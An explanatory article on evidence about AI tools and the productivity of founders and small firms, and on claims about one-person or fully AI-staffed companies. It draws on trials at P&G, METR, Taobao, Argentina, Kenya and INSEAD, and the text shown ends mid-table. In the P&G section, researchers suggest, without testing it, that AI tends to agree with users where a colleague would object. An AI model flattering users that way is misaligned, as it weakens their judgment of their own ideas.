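# AI tools and the productivity of founders and small firms, and whether fully AI-staffed companies exist

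## What has been claimed, and what would count as evidence

Generative AI tools produce text, computer code, images or speech on request. OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and founders and small firms have since started using such tools for programming, marketing, customer support and bookkeeping. Many newer products are AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email, a browser or a payment card. Agents take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one.

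Whether AI makes founders and small firms more productive is a separate question from whether companies without human staff exist. Productivity here means output for a given amount of input, such as tasks done per hour or revenue per worker. AI could double the output of every small firm in a country while all of them still needed people, and a company run entirely by agents could lose money every month. The famous predictions are mostly about headcount, while most of the careful measurement is of productivity, so people often cite evidence about one to support claims about the other.

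### The predictions

In early 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian that a group chat of technology chief executives had a "betting pool" on the first year there would be a "one-person billion-dollar company" (Fortune, 2024). He said this would have been unimaginable without AI and "now will happen". Altman gave no year, and "billion-dollar" could refer to a firm's sales or its valuation. Fortune took it to mean a billion-dollar valuation without a single hire. The Economist's *How Artificial Intelligence could create first solo unicorn*, from August 2025, uses the same test, since a "unicorn" is an unlisted firm valued at $1 billion.

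The looseness mattered later, when the New York Times profiled a telehealth company that consisted of its founder and the founder's brother and was on track for $1.8 billion in sales that year. Altman told the newspaper by email that he appeared to have won the bet, according to Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam*. The bet was about the valuation of a one-person company, but this company had two people and the $1.8 billion was projected sales.

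Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a date at the company's developer conference in May 2025. His colleague Mike Krieger asked when "the first billion dollar company with one human employee" would come, and Amodei answered "2026", according to Sozai's machine transcript, *Code with Claude Opening Keynote*. Krieger's wording left open whether contractors count, and Amodei gave no odds. A figure of 70–80% confidence circulates, and *The Billion-Dollar Employee*, a web essay from Meaning in the Age of AI, links it to the conference, but it does not appear in the exchange on stage and no first-hand source for it has surfaced.

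Amodei repeated the forecast in May 2026 and said that two-person companies built with AI had already passed a billion dollars in valuation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026). Notes on the same talk, daax-dev's *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026), add that he said one person had a company worth "several hundred million" and called the seven months left in the year "an eternity on the exponential". By Amodei's own account, then, no one-person company had reached a billion dollars by May. The forecast runs until the end of December 2026.

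Both of these forecasts keep a human in charge. In 2025, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) went further and described an "AI-only firm" with no human employees, made up of a network of specialised agents under a central agent, with an AI chief executive that sets the strategy. Its hypothetical example was an insurer with no underwriters or claims adjusters that charges half the usual premium and settles claims in minutes. BCG said that no true AI-only firm existed yet, and that it did not know whether one would arrive in "five years or 15".

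The technical obstacles BCG listed were long chains of decisions, coordination among agents, memory, dealing with outsiders and physical work, so it expected the first such firms to appear in software, algorithmic trading or digital marketing. It saw some of these obstacles shrinking quickly. By its figures, the time that leading models could work on their own rose from just over an hour in May 2025 to more than 30 hours that September. The law was also an obstacle because no jurisdiction recognised an AI as a legal person, so BCG expected human founders to set the firm's mission, sign for it and carry its fiduciary duties (the legal duties to act in the company's interest).

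The title of Lichtenberg's *The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero* (2026) comes from Daniel Miessler, a security specialist who runs a company called Unsupervised Learning. It is a claim about what owners want. Miessler reasons that they would rather do all the work themselves than pay people for it, just as they would rather have machines on a factory floor. He uses "zero" to mean no ordinary workers. A few "rock-star generalist managers" may stay, and in the AI-managed company he describes, humans remain responsible for improving the AI. He gives a date only for a different forecast, that by 2028 people will see most companies with a pre-2023 structure as in danger of going out of business.

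Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Lichtenberg that the claim was "trivially true" of what a business would ideally like, but that it left out demand, since people would have no money to buy the products if nobody worked. This is a serious objection to an economy made up entirely of such firms, but the first such firm could still sell to people employed elsewhere.

In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (2026), Jerry Davis, who teaches management and sociology at the University of Michigan, is concerned more with how such firms would behave than with when they will arrive. He describes an "algorithmic corporation" that pursues shareholder value without restraint. It would find the lowest wage each worker will accept and the highest price each customer will pay, and hold auctions among its suppliers at every step. Nurses in the United States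 already bid against each other for shifts on apps such as ShiftKey. In a study by the Groundwork Collective, an advocacy group, 40 volunteers ordered the same items from the same stores at the same moment through the delivery service Instacart, and saw different prices. Instacart described the differences as short-term randomized tests. Companies with human managers did all of this, so the examples make the methods credible but leave open whether a firm without staff would use them more harshly. Davis thinks governments could prevent the worst of it by treating more contractors as employees, limiting price discrimination, and barring non-human entities from owning companies.

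### From AI tools to no human role

These predictions describe different kinds of company, which can be told apart by who does the work, who makes the decisions, and who holds the contracts and the bank account.

| Kind of business | Who does the work | Who decides | Who holds the contracts and the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with AI tools | People, with AI help on single tasks | People | People |
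| AI-native firm (built around AI from the start) | People and agents, in shares that vary a lot | People | People |
| AI-managed business | Agents, plus people for physical work | An agent makes the operating decisions | People |
| Fully AI-staffed company | Agents only, with no employees or contractors | Agents make all the operating decisions | A human founder or owner |
| Company with no human role | Agents only | Agents, including on the company's purpose | A legal entity under an algorithm's control |

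In Microsoft's "frontier firm", a concept from April 2025, agents carry out the core work and humans oversee them, so it belongs with the AI-native firms. BCG treats it as an earlier stage than its own AI-only firm, which is a fully AI-staffed company, since its human founders still sign.

The table has no row for the one-person company, because headcount and delegation to AI are separate matters. A one-person company has one human owner and no employees, though it may pay any number of contractors. The owner may use AI for everything or for nothing, so a self-employed plumber who never uses it still qualifies. If Altman's or Amodei's billion-dollar one-person company appeared, it would show that one person can own and direct a very large business, but not that an AI had made any of the business decisions.

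Contractors make it harder to say who does a company's work. Davis reports that the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees, or about 340 drivers for each employee. A firm using this model could have no employees and still depend on millions of people. Davis's algorithmic corporation hires human labour through an app, so it would count as an AI-managed business, whatever its official headcount.

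It also matters who controls the decisions. An agent may choose the stock and set the prices while a person approves each payment, and that person can still stop anything that costs money. Evidence should also cover who steps in when the agent gets stuck, and how often, since founders who describe a business as autonomous do not always count those hours.

BCG's legal point about contracts is compatible with an argument that Davis quotes from the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki. Anonymous business entities are easy to create in the United States, and LoPucki argues that an algorithm in control of one could exercise the entity's rights, including the rights to own property and enter into contracts. The AI is not a legal person, but the company is, and LoPucki disputes that a human has to stand behind it. A bank might still refuse to open an account for a company with no human behind it.

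### Levels and measures of productivity

A gain from AI can appear at the level of a task, a worker, a firm or a whole economy, and it can shrink or disappear from one level to the next. If a founder uses AI to answer customer emails in half the time, the gain on that task is large, but the founder's overall gain depends on how much of the week went on emails. The firm gains only if the founder uses the spare hours profitably, and the economy as a whole may not gain at all if the extra sales would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

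Counts of businesses are a common economy-level figure, but it is easy to read too much into them. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of Census Bureau data, which found a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025 while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes the rise to AI agents. But a new firm may sell nothing, and people also go into business alone because they cannot find a job.

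At the level of the firm, researchers and journalists mostly use five measures, and each has a blind spot:

- Revenue is the money that comes in from customers. It misses costs, so a firm that spends heavily on advertising, or passes most of each sale on to suppliers, looks as good as one that keeps the money.
- Profit is what remains after costs. It misses the founder's unpaid hours, and it makes a young firm that is spending to grow look like a failing one.
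- Revenue per worker misses everybody who is off the payroll. DoorDash's figure comes out more than 300 times higher if only employees count as workers than if the drivers count too.
- Funding is the money investors put in. It tracks their expectations, and it can mislead in the other direction as well, because a firm that needs fewer staff may need to raise less.
- Valuation is the price investors put on the whole firm, often on the strength of buying a small part of it. It misses whether the firm has sold anything yet.

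A billion-dollar valuation and a billion dollars of annual profit are therefore wildly different achievements, and "billion-dollar company" covers both.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to a treatment, such as an AI assistant or a course on how to use one, and the rest form the control group. With enough people in each, the groups start out alike on average in skill, ambition and luck, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment. This is the most direct way to test for cause. However, the result covers only the tool, founders and months studied, and AI models change faster than trials finish. Revenue also varies enormously between small firms, so a trial with a few hundred of them can miss a real effect. And researchers can't stop people in the control group from using ChatGPT on their own,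 which shrinks the measured difference.

Before-and-after comparisons use existing records, so they can cover far more firms. The simplest ones compare one year with another. The payments company Stripe told Kahn that the median business among its new customers of 2026 was making 50% more revenue than the 2025 group had at the same stage. But the two groups are different businesses, and Stripe may have attracted stronger ones in 2026.

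A better design adds a comparison between firms. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They used each startup's mix of occupations just before ChatGPT came out to estimate its AI exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, which averaged 31%. They then compared how more and less exposed startups changed after the release. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all startups equally, such as a general slump, but not the effect of a shock that hit exposed firms harder for some other reason. To address that, the team repeated the analysis without technology industries and without states such as California and New York, and the estimates held up.

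Firms exposed to AI did not necessarily use it, although Gupta and colleagues found that exposed firms increased their AI-related job advertisements more. The data were also incomplete, since the team could match only 45% of the startups to sales data and 20% to activity on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. The team used GitHub activity to measure software output.

Surveys of owners are the best way to learn how many firms use AI and what they use it for. They can also cover things that no database records, such as hours saved or a hire the owner decided against. But they are poor evidence of cause and effect, because an owner who reports that AI raised sales is guessing what sales would have been without it. Owners who are enthusiastic about AI may also be more likely to respond.

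A case report describes a single business, usually from its founder's account or a journalist's visit. It is weak evidence about productivity because people rarely write about founders who used the same tools and got nowhere. But a single case can prove that a company with no human staff exists, provided that someone outside the company has checked who did the work, who made the decisions and what the accounts contained. The telehealth company that Altman regarded as a winning bet shows why that check matters. Techdirt argued that the New York Times had fallen for a scam in its coverage of the company. Even accurate sales and headcount figures don't show how a firm won its customers or who outside the payroll served them.

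## Experiments on single tasks and small teams

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer goods company, that directly tested whether AI lets one person do the work of a team. Between May and July 2024, researchers gave some of the company's professionals AI and others a colleague, then compared what they produced. Each of the 791 participants spent a working day on a real product problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming.

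### One person with AI against a pair without it

Participants were randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair combined a commercial specialist with someone from research and development, because P&G staffs its early product work that way. The AI groups had an hour of training in how to prompt a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, then used it for the task. Participants came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. They knew that the best proposals would be presented to the heads of their business units. Human experts then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which group each had come from.

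| Group | Proposals | Quality compared with working alone without AI | Share rated in the top tenth | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | (baseline) | 5.8% | 381 |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | 412 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

The quality figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 lifts an average proposal above about 64% of those that people wrote alone without AI. One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, and adding a colleague to a person with AI made almost no difference to average quality. These effects are moderate, and the group a proposal came from explained only about 2% of the variation in quality. The rest came from differences between people, ideas and graders.

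At P&G, AI supplied some of the expertise that a second person would have brought. This matters for solo founders because people often take on a cofounder so that one can build the product and the other can sell it. When P&G staff worked alone without AI, researchers proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed marketable ones. With AI, that difference disappeared. Staff who rarely worked on new products also did much better alone with AI than alone without it (+0.32), while pairing them up without AI hardly helped (+0.02).

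A colleague still helped in two ways that matter to a founder. Pairs with AI were the only group that produced clearly more proposals in the top tenth, and a startup usually depends more on one very good idea than on a decent average. Pairs without AI were the best at recognising their own best idea, picking it about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for the groups with AI. The researchers suggest that AI tends to agree with its users where a colleague would object, though they did not test this explanation. The ideas the AI groups chose were still better, because all five of their ideas were better to begin with.

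These scores are weak evidence about a founder's revenue. The participants had spent ten to twelve years at P&G on average, and the company gave them a problem that it already considered worth solving. It also had the laboratories, factories and retail distribution to take a good proposal further. A founder has to find the problem, build the product and persuade strangers to pay for it, and a cofounder shares that work for years, whereas teammates in the experiment worked together for a day. The graders may also have been impressed by the length of the proposals written with AI, which were more than twice as long as the others. However, GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so a person with current tools might do considerably better.

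### Felt and measured speed in programming

Programming is often the largest task for founders who sell software, and the evidence on how AI affects it has changed direction since 2025. Early that year METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

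The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). Yet the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. It came from models that are several generations old, used by people who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. The misjudgment is still relevant because it showed that competent people can use a tool for months without noticing that it slows them down. Kwa attributes the misjudgment partly to inexperience with AI, and adds that programming with AI is often more fun, which may lead people to do it more than is useful. Small-business owners could misjudge what AI has done for them in the same way.

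METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits in about 4% less. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The confidence interval for the returning group ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did told METR they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the real gain was probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking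 part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

Other methods don't require people to give up AI, but they provide a weaker comparison. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, using a language model to estimate how long each job would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but only on jobs for which the staff had chosen to use a coding agent. The METR researcher who did the analysis treats the figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

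METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 48 founders and managers, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but on three differently worded questions about the value of their work, the median gains were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

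The latest result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November. In this pilot, all participants used AI to make the same model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the task was fixed, participants could not hold back awkward jobs. The pilot compared two models, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI, but it does show how quickly estimates of that gain go out of date.

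Much larger samples also show that AI now increases the amount of code people write. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) linked records of AI use to the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared users with similar non-users. Developers with tools that complete lines of code made 40% more commits, which are saved changes to a program. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work in conversation with the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. People who adopt new tools early may differ from others in ways the comparison misses, but it is hard to attribute an effect this large to those differences alone.

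As of late 2026, it is reasonable to believe a founder who says coding agents save a lot of time. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much, partly because the people who benefit most will no longer work without them.

### Faster service, but the same problems came back

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in after-sales customer service, a task that almost every small firm has. The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba randomly gave some of the human chat staff on its shopping platform Taobao an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a message with a solution. Staff could send, edit or ignore the draft.

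With the assistant, Taobao's staff identified problems sooner and finished chats faster, and customers gave them higher ratings. But the number of customers who came back with the same problem within three days showed no statistically significant change. Whether an owner would conclude that the tool improved service therefore depends on whether they judge it by ratings or by unsolved problems. Staff follow fairly standard procedures for refunds and exchanges, so the AI could probably change the conversation more than the outcome.

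The rate of repeat contacts stayed flat on average, so the company apparently spent less labour on each problem without leaving more of them unsolved. If staff had become faster by brushing customers off, more customers would have returned.

An earlier study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) measured the number of problems resolved per hour in technical support for businesses. According to Ni and colleagues, that number rose while average customer satisfaction hardly changed. A firm choosing a support tool could draw opposite conclusions from the two studies about whether AI makes customers happier.

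On Taobao, the staff whom customers had rated lowest before the experiment improved the most, but the top fifth got worse. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back within three days. Taobao staff handle several chats at once, and when these top performers used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that had been working well. A founder who answers every customer personally may have more in common with these top performers than with a new recruit.

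### Who gains most

Most such experiments take place inside one firm or occupation, where hiring has already selected fairly similar people. To compare people with very different schooling, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. They had to work through several sources of information and reply with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1.

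Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree or other post-school course outscored the less educated group by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter of that. The less educated group improved by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group by 0.834. The more educated group kept a small lead, partly because they gave the assistant more detailed instructions.

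Participants then answered further questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used AI earlier did no worse than the control group, and the less educated did slightly better (by 0.171 standard deviations), so they had not simply handed the task over and learned nothing. Those who did well had generally used the assistant heavily while also putting in sustained effort themselves. However, among those who had used AI, a gap of 0.200 between the education groups remained when they worked without it.

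This is encouraging for solo founders, who have to do bookkeeping, contracts and advertising with little training in most of them. Several earlier experiments had similar results. Cruces and colleagues report that in one experiment with 758 BCG consultants, those whose initial performance was in the lower half improved by about 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

They also list exceptions. In records of more than 160,000 software developers, the gains from AI were concentrated among the experienced. Among Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI business adviser, those who were already doing well gained, while the weaker ones did worse. A plausible reason for the difference is that the Argentine task came with everything needed to solve it. In a real business, the owner has to work out which problem to ask about and recognise bad advice, and weaker owners may be worse at both.

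### Why faster tasks need not make a richer firm

A simple formula gives the effect of faster tasks on a whole week's work. Suppose that a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays as it was. If the work used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − s, and the faster part now takes s/k. Speed is the inverse of time, so total speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

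If a founder works 50 hours a week and spends 40% of them, or 20 hours, on tasks that AI makes twice as fast, those tasks take 10 hours and the whole week's work takes 40. The founder is then 1.25 times as fast overall. If AI made those tasks ten times as fast, the founder would be about 1.56 times as fast overall. Even if AI did them instantly, the other 30 hours of work would remain, so the founder could be at most about 1.67 times as fast.

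The share of the week that AI can help with therefore matters more than its speed. Doubling the founder's speed on 80% of the work would give the same 1.67 gain as doing 40% of it instantly. The formula also assumes that the AI's work needs no checking. If the founder spent five of the ten saved hours on corrections, the gain would fall from 1.25 to 1.11.

The formula can understate the benefit because it holds the mix of work fixed. A founder who keeps working 50 hours could still spend 20 of them on the faster tasks and get twice as much of them done. Without AI, the same work would have taken 70 hours, so by this measure the founder is 1.4 times as productive. METR (2026), a note on measuring gains from AI, shows that under simple assumptions the gain in value lies between the formula's figure and this one, so here between 25% and 40%. People tend to do more of whatever now takes less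 time, including what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which they would not have done otherwise. A founder's repeated redesigns of the company website may be an example. The range also depends on people knowing where AI helps them, which the developers in METR's 2025 study did not.

Where the gain falls in that range depends on how useful the extra output is when nothing else increases. Kwa applies this to Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to be half of a researcher's job and AI helped with nothing else, the formula above would give a factor of 1.78. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which assumes that researchers can put much of the additional code to good use. If the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, the factor could not exceed 2. Others at METR disagree with the estimate, and Kwa acknowledges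 that AI may write longer code for the same purpose.

Evidence from ordinary software firms gives less support to the idea that extra code is useful. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data on 718 firms from a company whose product tracks the work of engineering teams, and compared early adopters of AI with later ones. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are batches of code for a colleague to review. The number of tasks and projects they finished did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more of the code needed changes, so work piled up at the review stage. Total employment did not change measurably either. A solo founder has no colleague to review the code, and must either spend time checking it or sell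 it unchecked.

The gains that Demirer and colleagues found were also smaller for released software than for coding activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that developers whose coding activity rose by 180% started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human steps between writing code and releasing it, and estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort in releasing software. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

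For many founders, the slowest step will be finding customers. Suppose a one-person firm can serve 10 new customers a month but attracts only five. If AI doubles its capacity to 20, its sales stay the same. The founder can spend the time saved on selling and may win one or two more customers, but competitors with the same tools also have more time to approach the same people. Competitors may also cut their prices, in which case customers get much of the benefit and the founder's income stays about the same.

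## Trials that measured founders' revenue and profit

Few randomized trials track what founders earn. Two have followed founders' own businesses, one in Kenya and one in an international startup programme. Their main results appear to differ widely, but the trials tested different things.

### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (*Management Science*), Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice on 640 small business owners in Kenya in 2023. They recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI, and kept only those who completed three surveys about their business before the trial started. The typical owner was 26 years old, had a degree and had been in business for a year. About two-thirds farmed or sold food or clothing. The owners' profits averaged about 19,600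 Kenyan shillings a month, or roughly $120.

The researchers gave 322 of these owners, chosen at random, an AI adviser on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It was instructed to answer each question with three to five cheap, practical strategies, and owners could type a number to read more about any of them. When a café owner asked how to earn more, for example, the suggestions covered the menu, food waste, customer service, promotions and community events. The researchers warned owners that some of the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow. Nearly nine in ten owners with the adviser asked it at least one question.

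The 318 owners in the control group got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. If they had received nothing, the owners with AI might have reported better results simply because somebody had tried to help them. Otis and colleagues chose guides because people rarely read them. Almost no one mentioned the guides when describing what they had changed, so the trial in effect compared AI advice with no advice.

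Over the next two months or so, the owners answered four more surveys about their sales and profits in the past week and the past month.

| Average in the follow-up surveys (Kenyan shillings) | With the AI adviser | With the guides |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit | 25,987 | 25,699 |
| Weekly profit | 6,953 | 6,976 |
| Monthly revenue | 54,832 | 51,392 |
| Weekly revenue | 15,702 | 15,965 |

The owners with AI were ahead on two measures and behind on the other two. The researchers combined all four into one index, adjusted it for each firm's earlier performance, and found no detectable average effect.

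The true average effect could still be large enough to matter to an owner. In a 2024 revision of their paper, Otis and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Given how widely profits and revenue varied in the control group, that range runs from a loss of about 7% to a gain of nearly 20%. When they capped extreme values more strictly, the estimate fell to −0.01, so the small average gain came from the highest earners.

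### Gains for stronger owners, losses for weaker ones

Otis and colleagues then split the owners at the median of their profits and revenue before the trial, and compared the AI adviser with the guides within each half. In the weaker half, owners with the AI adviser did nearly 10% worse than those with the guides. In the stronger half, owners with the AI adviser may have done over 15% better. The experiments on single tasks had mostly found the opposite, with the least skilled people gaining the most.

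Subgroup results deserve suspicion, because researchers who split their sample in enough ways will eventually find a difference by luck. This team had registered its plan in August 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first follow-up survey. The plan named three splits: earlier performance, gender, and previous use of ChatGPT. Only earlier performance made a difference. After a correction for having run three tests, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for that gap. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none.)

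The loss among weaker owners is better supported than the gain among stronger owners, with corrected p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 respectively. The confidence interval for the gain in the 2024 revision includes a small loss, which explains the "may" in the published abstract. A few very successful firms make averages in the stronger half harder to estimate precisely.

The estimated gap between the halves also shrank as the team revised the paper, from 0.27 standard deviations in 2024 to nearly 0.25 in a later preprint and just over 0.20 in the journal. The results were weakest in another planned analysis, which put revenue and profit on a scale similar to a logarithm. The researchers now consider that scale unsuitable because it gives enormous weight to owners who report earning nothing. Their argument is reasonable, but readers who prefer the logarithmic scale should be less sure of the result.

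One limit of the trial is that owners reported their own earnings, and nobody checked them against records. Two months is also a short time to measure earnings. An owner who pays for advertising in September may not see the new customers until December, so part of the loss could be an investment that had not yet paid off. And because the trial randomized only access to the AI, the weak performers may have differed from the others in other ways, such as having poorer judgment, less cash to act on the good suggestions, or a business in a trade where little could be done.

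### Harder questions or worse choices

The researchers changed their explanation for why the weaker owners in the Kenyan trial lost money, so accounts of the trial differ. In the February 2024 version, Otis and colleagues attributed the losses to the weaker owners' questions, which asked for help with more challenging business tasks. Some summaries, including one by the Innovation Growth Lab, still repeat this explanation.

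The team later abandoned that explanation. For the 2024 revision, it trained a statistical model to predict from owners' questions alone whether they came from the weaker or the stronger half. The model was right 49.2% of the time, worse than always guessing the larger group. Both halves asked about similar things, such as new business ideas, livestock and keeping customers, sent a median of eight or nine messages, and got similar advice. The published paper therefore points to differences in which advice the owners chose to follow.

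The evidence for this comes from owners' descriptions of what they changed. Among the weaker owners, 41% of those without AI mentioned discounts or advertising, and the AI adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Among the stronger owners, the adviser made no clear difference to the share. Stronger owners with AI described changes specific to their business and often credited the AI for them. One began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts. The researchers think generic advice hurt the weaker owners, because cutting prices without selling more reduces revenue, and advertising that attracts nobody only adds costs.

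The loss is better established than this explanation for it. The paper's appendix shows that among owners who never had the AI adviser, the stronger half mentioned discounts or advertising more often than the weaker half (55% versus 41%), so promotions were evidently compatible with doing well. The adviser raised the weaker owners' rate to roughly that of the stronger ones. If promotions hurt the weaker owners, it was probably because their margins were too thin or the discounts were badly aimed, but the trial measured neither. The text analysis was also exploratory, and the survey questions planned in advance, on topics such as management practices and innovation, showed no consistent pattern.

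A World Bank trial of business training in Tanzania, which did not involve AI, had similar results. In *The Profits of Wisdom*, Bardasi, Gassier and colleagues found that a basic course changed nothing. An enhanced course led owners to adopt new practices, but on average it raised neither revenue nor profit. Owners with little experience lost revenue, while those with more experience gained. Business advice from any source may be risky for people who cannot yet tell which parts suit them.

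The HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, which revisits the Kenyan trial, concludes that results depend on the user's ability to choose and execute. It also dates the research to "early in the generative AI era". The adviser ran on GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and is now very old. It had only what an owner typed, with no current information, and it listed ideas without working out whether any would be profitable. A current model could go through the owner's accounts and calculate how many extra sales a discount would need. Whether that would help weaker owners is unknown, but the 10% loss should not be read as an estimate for today's tools.

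### Teaching startups where to use AI

Rembrand Koning, who worked on the Kenyan trial, also helped run the trial that found by far the largest effect on revenue. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied what they call the "mapping problem" of finding out where and how AI creates value in a firm's work. A founder with the best tools available can still use them only to polish emails, because that is the use that comes to mind.

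The trial took place in autumn 2025 inside the AI Founder Sprint, an online programme run by the business school INSEAD. It covered 515 young startups in several parts of the world, and the median team had four people. Buteau writes in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a blog summary of the paper, that just over half of the startups had launched a product and about a third had revenue.

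All of the startups got AI. Each received about $25,000 in credits and tools from companies including OpenAI and Google Cloud, along with three hours of technical training a week. The difference lay in a weekly one-hour workshop. For the 260 startups in the control group, it covered standard entrepreneurship, such as working out who the ideal customer is and testing ideas cheaply. The other 255 studied how particular companies had reorganized their work around AI. Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, describes four of these cases:

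- Gamma, which makes presentation software, used AI to spot how people used the product and to generate new versions of it. One product manager could then release features that had previously taken a team.
- Ryz Labs gave the same product description to several AI coding tools at once, built three versions, and changed the best one during a call with a test user.
- FazeShift automated the whole chain of collecting unpaid invoices, where clerks had been copying data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. People now handle only the exceptions.
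- Ranger sold software testing as a manual service, learned which steps were routine, automated those, and put off raising money from investors.

By the end, the startups that had studied such cases had found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, 44% more than the control group's 6.1. They completed 12% more tasks and were 18% (11 percentage points) more likely to have acquired paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times the control group's. They sought 39.5% less outside capital, and their demand for labour was unchanged.

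Every startup in the trial had AI, so the comparison tests the value of knowing where to use it. The near doubling of revenue does not show what a founder gains from having AI. The result suggests that founders with good tools miss many opportunities to use them, even after weeks of technical training.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that AI itself improves a firm's performance. That follows only if the case studies worked by getting founders to use AI more. But the cases also contained ordinary business lessons, such as selling a service by hand before automating it, or testing several prototypes before settling on one, which could help a founder who used very little AI. Buteau reports that, by the paper's estimate, each additional AI use raised revenue by 26%. This is the same revenue result divided among the 2.7 additional uses, on the assumption that they caused all of it, so it isn't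 separate evidence. Compounding 26% over 2.7 uses gives a factor of about 1.9.

Nielsen reports that the extra tasks were almost all internal, such as building products and financial models, and that the startups did no more selling or pitching than the control group. They still ended up with more paying customers, so a lack of something to sell had been a bottleneck for at least some of them. *The Mapping Problem*, a blogger's notes on the paper, adds that the effect on customers was larger among startups that had none at the start. A firm with a finished product and too few buyers might gain much less.

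### How one breakout can double an average

When a few firms earn most of the money, average revenue can almost double without the typical startup earning almost twice as much. The table shows ten invented firms, first without any help and then under two scenarios for how a course affected them.

| Firm | No course | One firm breaks out | Every firm with sales grows by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | $0 each | $0 each | $0 each |
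| 5 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $3,800 |
| 6 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $3,800 |
| 7 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $7,600 |
| 8 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $11,400 |
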